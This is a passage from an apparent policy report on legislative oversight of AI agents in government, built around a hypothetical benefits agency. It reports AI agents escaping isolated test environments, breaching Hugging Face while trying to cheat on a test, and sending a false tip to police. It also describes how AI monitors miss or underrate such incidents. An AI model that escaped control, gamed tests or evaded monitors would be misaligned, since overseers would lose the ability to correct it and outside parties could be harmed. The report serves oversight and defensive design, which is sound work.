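OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring system on the recorded behaviour from July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

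The replay is encouraging evidence that the monitor can recognise this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened in July. The replay also cannot show that people would have acted on the alert, and in June they did not. OpenAI ran the test itself and, as Diario TI notes, nobody outside the company has published a validation of it.

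A real case followed on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives the times from OpenAI's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets a reply from the outside service |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alarm of the highest priority |
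| 10:05 | A person begins to review it |
| 12:34 | The run ends |

OpenAI says this was flagged within 15 minutes and that a human review began three minutes later. That is fast detection of unstaged misconduct, but the run continued for almost two and a half hours after the review began. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* reports that an automatic stop failed and a member of staff eventually ended the run by hand. In that time, the benefits agency's agents would complete about 10,000 runs.

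OpenAI then searched its records and found similar cases, some of which the monitor had rated as less severe than they were. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives one cause: when the agent had failed to get the information it wanted, the system sometimes treated this as evidence that the agent had not got out at all. The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake by clearing an unchecked payment because the tenancy later turned out to be genuine. The monitor should judge whether the agent made the check, since the next tenancy may be false.

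OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the September case. The Tribune reports that the system now covers all the company's own use of Codex. It also covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of Astra and any model that matches or exceeds it.

Outsiders have examined only an earlier version of the system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it was until 21 July. METR estimated that this version covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

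On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developer. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which should provide more evidence.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

The agency can count false alarms because people read them and find nothing wrong. Missed violations are much harder to count because nobody reads them, and they may come to light months later or not at all. Mediafax reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August. A June miss rate calculated in early July would have left that case out.

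Random sampling is a poor way to find rare violations, and it gets worse once the monitor has removed most of them. In the worked example, the reviewer misses about one violation a day among some 99,000 unflagged runs. Two people who each read 24 of these runs a day would find a violation about every five and a half years. If they instead read runs that the reviewer flagged and the investigator then cleared, they would find one about every three weeks, because those roughly 980 daily runs contain nearly one violation a day on average.

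A model can read many more runs than people can, which is the idea behind OpenAI's random 5% sample. If the reviewer finds two violations a day in that sample, the probes are probably missing about 40 a day (2 divided by 0.05). This estimate excludes violations the reviewer also misses.

Planted test cases measure the miss rate more directly. The committee's staff create runs with known violations, using invented claimants and payments that reach no one, and mix them with real runs. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Even if it catches all 50, it could still miss up to about 6% of such cases. The tests should also cover the officers who read the flags. If the officers do not know which cases are planted, the staff can measure how often they miss a violation too.

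Planted cases have to resemble real misconduct, and testers can only plant what they have imagined. Replayed incidents avoid this problem because they really happened, but there are few of them, and developers may already have adjusted the monitor to catch them. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the system). These methods have different gaps, so it makes sense to use all of them.

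Two monitors that use different evidence provide another way to estimate how many violations go undetected. Suppose that in one month the fixed rules find 60 violations, the reviewer finds 80, and 48 appear on both lists. The reviewer found 48 of the rules' 60 cases, or 80%. If it finds the same share of all violations, its 80 cases are 80% of a total of 100. The two lists together contain 92, so both monitors missed about eight. If they tend to overlook the same runs, the number missed is higher.

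All these estimates go out of date when the agency changes models. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports a warning from OpenAI that it would have much less confidence in its current monitors if monitorability keeps falling as it did with Astra. The agency should therefore repeat its planted tests on each new model version before that version handles real claims, and report the results separately for each kind of misconduct.

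### Computing costs and tired staff

In this invented example, the agency would pay $5,000 a day for a model to read all 100,000 of its runs. Probes can reduce that cost considerably. If they flag 10% of runs, and the agency sends the model those runs plus a random 5% of the rest, the model reads 14,500 runs. The cost falls to about $725 a day, plus whatever the model company charges for running the probes.

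Anthropic reduced the extra computing by more in a related system, which checks a model's outputs for violations of its policies. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, it went from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on risky cases. An agency may not achieve the same reduction, because an agent's misconduct can depend on events many steps apart, and a light check of each step could miss it.

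Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. At an invented rate of $50 an hour, the 14 hours of daily reading would cost $700, about as much as the reviewer model with probes in front of it. Without the investigating agent, the 504 hours would cost about $25,000. It is therefore worth spending more on a careful investigating agent if it spares staff even a modest share of the false alarms.

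The staff's attention is also limited. Security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout, as Srikumar and Nguyen report in their opinion article. Burnout has other causes too, and the figure doesn't show how much of it comes from alerts. An officer who reads the reviewer's flags directly would find one genuine violation in about 112 flags, and after four days of harmless cases she may no longer be reading closely. If tired officers recognise only 60% of the eight violations that reach them each day, the system finds fewer than five of the original ten.

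The agency can guard against this by limiting how many flags each officer reads in a day and raising the threshold for low-risk runs when the queue grows too long. It should record each change and estimate how many more violations the monitor will miss at the higher threshold. Otherwise the committee could mistake a shorter queue for better conduct by the agents.

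## Choosing who receives the reports

Suppose the overseer finds that the benefits agency's agents have paid 3,000 claims this month that had no match in the landlord register. The agency's director could stop such payments within minutes of reading the report, but she might prefer that nobody else read it, since she approved the instruction that caused the payments. The legislative committee has no such reason to keep the report private, but it cannot stop a payment itself and may not meet for another two weeks.

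Other possible recipients have their own weaknesses. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would relate to a public agency, though the details vary by country.

| Recipient | Independence | Access to records | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency managers | None, because the reports concern their own decisions | Full and immediate | Know the claims and the software | Can stop an agent at once |
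| Board | Some, but it shares the agency's reputation | Full on paper, usually through the managers | Mixed, and members often work part-time | Can replace managers and change policy |
| Outside auditor | Moderate, and weaker if the agency chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on accounts, less certain on AI | Can publish criticism but not give orders |
| Regulator | Fairly high, unless ministers can dismiss its head | Whatever the law grants | Strong in its own field | Can issue orders and fines |
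| Inspector general | High on paper | Direct, with power to demand documents | Knows the agency well | Can recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Court | High | Mostly what the parties produce | Little on AI | Can give binding orders, once somebody sues |
| Legislature | High, except when members protect their own party's government | Can demand records, but the executive may resist | Little without specialist staff | Can change the law and the budget, slowly |

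Managers should receive the urgent alerts, because nobody else can act as quickly. Somebody outside the agency should receive the same alerts at the same time, so that the managers cannot quietly drop them. A court is a poor choice, since a tenant who received too much money is unlikely to sue. A regulator could do the job well, although any fine it imposed would come out of the budget that pays the tenants. For a public agency, the main candidates are an inspector general and the legislature.

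### Watchdogs inside the executive

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse from inside a government body. The US federal government has 70 whose posts were created by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Most have nearly every legal power that an overseer's principal would need. They have direct access to the agency's records, they can subpoena documents and hire their own staff, and the head of the agency usually cannot stop an audit. They report to both the agency head and Congress. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days.

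Despite these powers, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general early in his second term without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. He told reporters that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs. A court found the removals improper but did not order reinstatement at that stage, because the president could give the notice and remove them again.

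Funding was another weak point. In September 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates inspectors general, and the council shut down for over a month. Its public library of reports and several web pages where people could report fraud went offline.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 Cabinet departments' inspectors general were dismissed. By May 2026, the departments' inspector general offices had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024.

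A 43-day government shutdown took up nearly a quarter of that half-year and may explain part of the fall. But the shutdown affected the whole government, and investigative reports fell most, by 54% to 59%, at the three offices that lost the most staff (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development). That suggests the staff cuts mattered too. The figures don't measure the quality of the reports, though the Partnership sees little reason to think the offices are writing fewer but more ambitious ones.

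Earlier presidents, including Obama and Biden, also removed inspectors general. One argument for letting presidents do so, which the Congressional Research Service notes, is that a stricter rule could protect officials who do their jobs badly. The Service also says that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has left it unclear how Congress could tighten the rules.

If only an inspector general received the overseer's reports, the president could stop them from reaching the committee by dismissing one person. The committee should therefore receive the reports directly and pay for the overseer from the legislature's own budget. An inspector general would still be a valuable second recipient, because inspectors general know their agencies and can investigate what the overseer finds.

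An auditor who works for the legislature is harder for the executive to dismiss, but officials can still refuse to cooperate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive for Congress. When it reviewed federal AI requirements for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments. By July 2025, agencies had implemented only four of the 35 recommendations that GAO had made to 19 agencies in December 2023 about carrying out such requirements. The benefits committee could expect similar results if it left the follow-up to its audit office and never used its own power over legislation and funding.

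### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators had to decide how to oversee government agencies long before AI. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two approaches. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe this approach as centralised, active, direct and costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators help citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, for example by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court. The legislators then respond to complaints.

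McCubbins and Schwartz answered critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight by arguing that members sensibly preferred fire alarms to patrols. On patrol, members spend most of their time examining conduct that breaks no rule, and they still see only a sample. With alarms, the people affected do the searching at their own expense, and a member who helps them gets the credit. But the alarm usually comes late. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes this kind of oversight as a response to something going badly wrong, usually with news coverage. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that committees often respond to alarms in ways that make them look good to interest groups and constituents.

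At the benefits agency, complaints would miss most of the serious violations. Suppose the ten on a given day are four wrongful refusals, four improper payments and two disclosures of private files. If half of the people wrongly refused complain, the committee hears of two violations. The people who were overpaid have a reason to keep quiet, and those whose files were disclosed may never find out. The hypothetical monitor, set to its middle threshold, would flag about eight of the ten for a reader.

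Automation removes much of the cost that made patrols unattractive. Paying people $50 an hour to read every run for ten minutes would cost about $835,000 a day. Having a model read them all and two people check the results would cost about $5,700, plus the computing for the investigating agent.

Once patrols take little effort, the main limit on oversight is the committee's attention. Eight violations a day come to about 2,900 a year. A committee that holds 40 hearings a year must choose which violations to examine, and its members may choose those that most embarrass the other party. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement about whether legislators lose control when they delegate. Some scholars assume that expert officials will mislead legislators, while others assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. An overseer that reads every run would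 reduce the officials' advantage in information, but only if the legislators understand and use what it finds.

The committee would also lose information if it stopped reviewing complaints. The overseer looks for runs that break the rules, so it may have nothing to report when a lawful decision leaves a family homeless. The family's complaint may be the committee's first sign that the rule itself is bad. Complaints also reveal violations that the overseer missed.

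Constant monitoring is also more intrusive than occasional checks. A member with free access to the agency's runs could look up a rival's housing claim, so the other party should be able to inspect a log of every request for a claimant's name.

### Losing the people who refuse, delay or leak

Legislators have long depended on government staff to reveal abuses, and AI could take away that source of information. Suppose a minister tells the benefits agency to reject claims from a district that voted against the government. If officers process the claims by hand, hundreds of them receive the order. Some might refuse or work slowly, and one might call a journalist. If AI agents process the claims, only one manager and one engineer may know about the order.

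The legal scholar O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive's human workforce is a significant check on it. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist abuse. An AI system would not fear prosecution or worry about its reputation, and the government could have it built to obey every order. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, adds that leaks and whistleblowers exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The scholars expect government AI systems to keep secrets by default, which may lead officials to use them for their most controversial work.

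*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) connects this to a larger argument about the US presidency. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president must control all executive power. In practice, no president could direct nearly 3 million employees, and Rozenshtein recalls how hard the bureaucracy was to govern when he was a Justice Department lawyer. AI could remove that limit, because officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo in every agency against his likely preferences.

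Rozenshtein describes four other ways in which AI could extend presidential power. AI-driven threats could justify lasting emergency powers, and automated messages could crowd out other voices. AI could also make national security decisions too quickly and secretly for anyone to review them. Finally, it could enforce every minor rule. At the benefits agency, agents could penalise every tenant who reported a new rent a week late, even though the legislature may have set the penalty expecting officers to ignore such cases. Rozenshtein argues that all of this is possible with today's technology or that of the next few years.

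The prediction that AIs will obey perfectly may be wrong. AI companies train models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions during the Hugging Face attack. But those agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that kind of disobedience can't replace an officer's refusal to follow an illegal order. A government might also demand a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. The research agenda lists attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse.

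Rozenshtein suggests that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug". Friction also has drawbacks. Officials who can delay an unlawful order can also delay a lawful one from an elected government, and tenants wait longer for their money. Officers who refuse an order can be wrong about the law. The research agenda leaves open which kinds of friction are worth keeping. A reasonable test is whether the delay protects anyone. The agency could pay routine claims in seconds and still require two named officials to approve any instruction that changes how agents treat a group of claimants.

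Replacing human officers with agents could also leave the legislature better informed. An agent's audit trail can include the minister's instruction word for word, while no log recorded what a human officer thought as she refused a claim. If the committee's overseer reads that trail, the overseer can partly replace the officer who would have called a journalist.

The executive would have to keep the records and hand them over. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to consult a central model of their own. He suggests that Congress could fund the model only if it preserves prompts, outputs and logs, but warns that a president's deliberations with it would raise executive privilege issues, the claim that some communications may stay confidential. A legislature could attach the same condition to a benefits agency's budget, where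 such a claim would be much weaker.

### The double black box

Oversight that relies on complaints ("fire alarms") works worst in secret programmes, because people cannot complain about something they do not know happened. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) examines governments' use of AI in national security. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers may be unable to explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps most people from learning what the system did.

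Secrecy and the difficulty of understanding AI systems make each other worse. Secrecy keeps outside experts from seeing a system whose failure they might be able to explain, while a legislator with a security clearance may see the result without being able to tell how the system reached it. Patel (2025) gives examples in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. Legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it.

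Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI, require reports to Congress like those for covert action, and create a joint committee on AI. Patel supports more reporting but points out that existing reporting models are designed for separate, identifiable actions. A battlefield system may run all day and produce a continuous stream of results, so Congress would have to decide which results it needs to hear about. An automated monitor could help by picking out individual decisions, but legislators would still have to define what it should look for.

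The monitor could run inside the secure network and send its findings to cleared staff in the legislature. But the executive usually decides what to classify and who may see it, so it could restrict the findings too. Before the system goes into use, the law should therefore give named committee staff a right to see the findings. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks has described Congress and the courts as imperfect and reactive overseers. A dispute over access after an incident would slow them further.

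Patel doubts that national security agencies will volunteer much information, but she offers some evidence that secrecy can be reduced. Congress has required officials to review certain opinions of the US surveillance court for release, and the published versions have shown the public how some secret programmes work.

### Approval before deployment

A committee that reads logs learns of an abuse only after the agents have begun it. O'Keefe wants Congress to intervene earlier, through a process modelled loosely on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate confirms heads of department but not most other staff, partly because one clerk can do only limited harm. O'Keefe argues that if a single AI system does the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department.

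His proposal, from May 2026, has six steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the areas most open to abuse. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI in those areas unless a statute allows it. Federal employees who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
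3. Congress approves two groups of systems in advance: those that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI tools, and those still in development and testing. It also funds prototypes generously.
4. The executive submits a specific proposal. This describes the models and safeguards, gives the test results, and says who may use the system and for what.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law approving that system. The law can set an expiry date, require regular reports, list permitted changes, and cancel the approval if the agency breaks a condition.
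6. Congress checks that the agency stays within the approval, and can allow wider use as its confidence grows.

O'Keefe prefers case-by-case approval because Congress cannot write a rule for every situation in advance. He gives the example of a system that combines government and commercial data to find crimes. An administration could use it to examine its opponents closely while ignoring its allies, perhaps without breaking any rule Congress had written. Judging a particular system, with its safeguards and test results, is easier than defining good behaviour for all systems.

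The benefits agency would probably fall outside the protected areas, and O'Keefe says Congress could exempt many agencies entirely. A legislature could still use the fifth step. The law that lets the agency use AI agents could require it to send complete records to the committee's overseer, and could cancel the permission if the agency stops sending them. O'Keefe notes that other AI systems might automate such reports, and the research agenda includes the question of whether government AI agents could automatically alert Congress or comply with subpoenas.

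Congress may be too divided to approve anything. Under the default ban, this gridlock would block new systems, whereas today it leaves the executive free to proceed. The ban itself would be hard to enact, since Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto limits on his own power and that a veto-proof majority is hard to imagine. Enforcement is another weakness, because the executive's own prosecutors would have to bring the criminal cases.

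O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular but thinks the alternative is worse. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, judges Congress poorly designed for oversight but finds that its oversight still significantly affects what agencies do. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Neither finding shows that members of Congress could judge an AI system well.

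The requirement could also leave the government with outdated technology. O'Keefe would approve routine changes in advance, such as security fixes and better user interfaces, but companies replace their models every few months. If each replacement needed a new law, agencies would run old models for years. Congress could instead approve a set of tests and let an agency install any version that passes them. The tests would have to be updated, since newer models may be better at looking harmless.

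O'Keefe's proposal avoids one separation-of-powers problem by using ordinary legislation. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision by itself. Under O'Keefe's proposal, both houses pass each approval and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Some supporters of the unitary executive may still object that Congress is directing the president's staff. Rozenshtein thinks courts could read the Constitution as allowing Congress to regulate the executive's AI. A US committee would find it harder to defend an overseer that stopped payments on the committee's orders, which is a good reason to limit a legislature's overseer to reporting.

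### An expert office for both parties

Members of Congress would need help to judge these proposals, and O'Keefe thinks they should not depend on the executive for it. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, with its own technical experts, who would run some tests and check the quality of tests run by agencies and outside firms. The office would have staff with security clearances and secure computers for work on secret systems. Evaluators would also need to look for hidden loyalties in a model, which an ordinary demonstration might not reveal.

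CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staff, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. O'Keefe expects each party to trust advice from its own experts more. The two sides might also produce rival accounts of the same test, so it would be sensible for the shared staff to run the tests and give both sides the raw results.

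The division matters because party loyalty affects whether legislators conduct oversight at all. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) report in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* that committees give the executive less attention when their own party holds the White House. If only the committee's chair received the overseer's reports, they could go unread for years. According to an essay from the University of Virginia School of Law, members generally lack steady incentives to put effort into oversight, so it tends to attract the most ideological ones, and public hearings tempt them to grandstand.

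Sending the reports to more committees may not help. Clinton et al. (2014) studied US agencies under a president from the opposing party and found that Congress had less influence than the president over an agency's policy when more committees monitored it. Each committee may also leave the work to the others. It is probably better to make one committee responsible and give its members from both parties the same reports.

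Parliamentary systems have faced this problem for longer, because the governing party usually controls the legislature. In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, is an officer of the House of Commons, and the monarch can remove them only at the request of both Houses. By long practice, an opposition member chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines the office's reports. Germany's Basic Law gives members of the Federal Court of Audit the independence of judges. It also requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one.

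The benefits committee could use both ideas. The overseer would send each report to the chair, the senior opposition member and the legislature's audit office at the same time. If the agency did not answer a serious report within 30 days, a quarter of the committee's members could put it on the agenda without the chair's consent. A minority might use this power to fill every meeting with minor findings, so the committee could limit the minority to one report per meeting and let the audit office decide which reports count as serious.

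## Designing the reports and checking them

Somebody has to decide what triggers the overseer's reports and what goes in them, even if the committee's chair, the senior opposition member and the legislature's audit office all receive them. The research agenda in Lawfare raises four designs for AI systems in government, but only as questions for research. A system could disclose wrongdoing to the legislature on its own, send live updates to a committee, comply with subpoenas automatically, or be audited by other AI systems without revealing sensitive information. The table gives one plausible version of each design for the benefits agency.

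| Design | What triggers it | What the committee receives | Who could block it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic disclosure | Signs of serious wrongdoing in a run | An alert with the run's records | Whoever trains or instructs the system, or controls its connection | False accusations, or silence |
| Live updates | The clock, for example every hour | Counts of runs, payments, flags and missing records | Agency engineers, by cutting the feed or redefining a category | Nobody reads them, or a total hides a serious case |
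| Automatic subpoena compliance | A valid subpoena | Every record that matches its terms | Agency lawyers, ministers or a court | The search misses relevant records or releases private ones |
| Audit without sensitive data | A schedule, or the committee's request | An answer, such as a count, with evidence that it is correct | The agency, by refusing access or limiting the data | The answer is correct, but staff asked the wrong question |

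Agents seem poorly suited to reporting their own wrongdoing. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, points out in a letter to OpenAI that none of the company's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July alerted a human. Anthropic's agents made the opposite mistake when they sent a false tip to a police department. If the benefits agency's agents wrongly suspected a crime in one run in 10,000, the committee would receive ten false accusations a day. Having a separate monitor make the reports, based on triggers written in advance, is safer. The triggers might include the disclosure of a protected address or an instruction to refuse claims from one district.

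Live updates are most useful when nothing seems to be happening, because without them an empty inbox could mean either good conduct or broken logging software. If an hourly message is ten minutes late, the audit office knows that something is wrong. The messages should contain only totals, because the agents start about 70 runs a minute and members might meddle in individual claims if they saw names. However, one ruinous payment among 31,000 proper ones barely changes the totals.

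A subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence. Software could find the requested records in minutes, but it might search in the wrong place. If the committee demanded every run "in which the tenancy was not confirmed" and the software searched the closing notes, it would miss the tenant's run, because its closing note reads "Tenancy confirmed". Releasing records without human review would also be reckless, because a forged subpoena could expose thousands of medical files. As a workable compromise, the software could collect the records at once and lodge a sealed copy with the audit office. The agency's lawyers would then have ten days to object to particular records, and committee staff would receive the rest.

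### What a usable report contains

A legislator should be able to see from a report what she has to decide, and her staff should be able to check the grounds for it. The report therefore needs a claim, the records behind it, the overseer's confidence, a list of what it did not examine, and a deadline for a human decision. If the overseer found 3,000 payments with no match in the landlord register, its report might look like this:

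| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 to 28 October, agents made 3,000 payments, worth 412,000 in total, after the landlord register returned no match. Agency rules forbid this. |
| Records | 3,000 run numbers, each with the register's reply, the payment and a proof that both are in the log. Example: run 20418, events 4 and 6. |
| Confidence that it happened | High. The treasury's list confirms 2,994 of the payments. The agency has not yet explained the other six. |
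| Confidence about the cause | Low. In 2,700 of the runs, the agent had an instruction to close the case the same day, but nobody has rerun these cases without it. |
| Not examined | Whether the tenancies were genuine. Any payments between 02:00 and 05:00 on 9 October, when the recorder was offline. The agent's reasoning in 900 runs that left no text. |
| Decision needed | Whether to ask the director to hold payments without a match until an officer has checked them. |
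| Who decides, and by when | The chair and the senior opposition member, by 17:00 on 3 November. |
| If nobody decides | Agents will probably make about 107 more such payments a day. |

The report gives separate confidence ratings for the event and its cause because the evidence for them differs. In the tenant's case, reruns traced the payment to an old case note, although the reasoning log gave the deadline as the cause. The meaning of "high" confidence also needs to be tested. If staff check 200 claims that the overseer labelled "high" and find 20 wrong, the committee should treat claims with that label as about 90% likely to be correct.

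An overseer could leave out the entry on what it did not examine, and nobody would notice. Anthropic told Congress that it had reviewed 141,006 runs for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to the company that it had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the review covered nearly everything or only the easiest part.

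### When an AI system writes the summary

US officials already use AI to write reports that Congress requires. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at an event on 12 June that an AI tool could draft an annual report from "all the papers" in five hours, compared with 200 hours of staff time (transcript of Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). When his interviewer raised hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and pointed to an hour-long training course and written policies.

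A colleague, deputy assistant secretary Jacob Glassman, had told a similar story in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He said he had told a short-staffed team to use the department's AI platform because he was unwilling to refuse Congress a report. The team told him it was their best report in five years, but he did not say which report it was.

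The Pentagon has an obvious reason to want help with its reports. The number Congress requires from it rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rogelberg notes that nobody has established whether the AI-assisted work is any good. The praise for Glassman's report came from the people who produced it, and outsiders cannot check the report against its sources because it is unnamed. Five hours also leaves little time for checking. If the papers ran to 1,000 pages, reading them at two minutes a page would take about 33 hours.

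Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports a GAO finding that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Another government tool shows more clearly what can go wrong. In 2025, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, built an AI tool to review Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program to Tear Up Veterans Affairs* reports that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to 'munch' Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims* adds that it read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The engineer used outdated, inexpensive models. A current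 model would probably misread fewer amounts, but it would still miss everything after the first 10,000 characters if given the same excerpts.

Omissions like this are harder to catch than errors. Anyone who compares $34 million with the contract can see the mistake, but a reader can't tell from a fluent summary that half the contract is missing. Ordinary software can do part of the checking for the benefits committee. It can recompute every total from the log, number the overseer's findings, and confirm that each number appears either in the report or in a list of findings left out. Without this check, a summariser that dropped 2% of the agency's roughly 2,900 detected violations a year would omit 58 of them unnoticed.

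That check would not catch softened wording, such as calling the disclosure of a medical file "a data handling issue". Staff themselves have to compare a random sample of the original findings with the summary.

Caputo suggests that AI could let Congress query large sets of government records at much lower cost. This would probably help the benefits committee more than a better summary of the agency's own account, because its staff could ask about matters the agency had left out. To do this, the staff would need access to the agency's records.

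### When lawmakers asked for the logs

On 10 August 2026, 29 US House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from security tests and hacked other companies, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to OpenAI, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, the members asked the company to release the logs publicly and answer 23 questions within two weeks. They also asked for the models' reasoning text or a detailed description of it.

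Both companies replied, but neither released its logs. Anthropic told the members that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, and Casar answered that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. OpenAI pointed to outside investigations, including the one by Wijk and colleagues. Casar objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators, supervised their six days of access and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May.

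A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. The two letters give different lengths for the period, but in both accounts the company under investigation decided what the investigators could see. Who sets the terms would matter even more under Caputo's proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards. An agency that chose its own auditor and data could make courts more likely to defer to it.

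Republican Senator Josh Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded documents on its policies and on how it had dealt with rogue agents, with a deadline of 1 October, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

The House members' letters were requests, not subpoenas, so the companies faced no legal penalty for declining. The letters also asked for public release, which gave the companies a respectable reason to refuse. The members' questions concern software vulnerabilities that might still have been unpatched, and complete logs could have shown attackers how to exploit them. Letting the legislature's staff read the logs privately would have avoided most of that danger. The benefits committee should write such access into the law that permits the agents, because it will have less bargaining power once something has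 gone wrong.

### Checking confidential records

Staff with security clearances, like those in O'Keefe's proposed congressional office, can learn the most, because they read the original records and can follow up anything odd. But legislators and the public have to take the staff's word for what they found. The staff also can't read everything. Three people reading in a secure review room for six eight-hour days, at ten minutes a run, can get through only 864 runs, less than 1% of what the agency's agents complete in a day, so they need an AI system in the room to search the rest. The committee should choose that system itself, since Wijk and colleagues had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack they were investigating.

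Redaction lets staff take records out of the room, but an agency could black out an embarrassing line along with the tenant's name. The log's hashes can limit this. When the recorder saves a record, it can hash each field separately, together with a long random number, and then hash the results:

`h = H( H(name, s₁), H(register reply, s₂), H(payment, s₃) )`

To hide the name, the agency withholds the name and the random number s₁ but hands over the hash of the two. The auditor hashes the other two fields herself, combines the three hashes and compares the result with the hash in the log. If they match, the agency has hidden the name and altered nothing else. The random number stops her from discovering the name by hashing every name on the electoral roll. The recorder has to hash the fields this way when it first saves the record, or the log will contain the wrong kind of hash.

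The committee can also query the records without removing them. Its staff might write a short program that counts refusals by nationality, have it run inside the agency's systems and take out only the totals. If agency employees run the program, they learn what the committee suspects and could use doctored data. The audit office should therefore run it, on a copy of the records that it has checked against the lodged roots.

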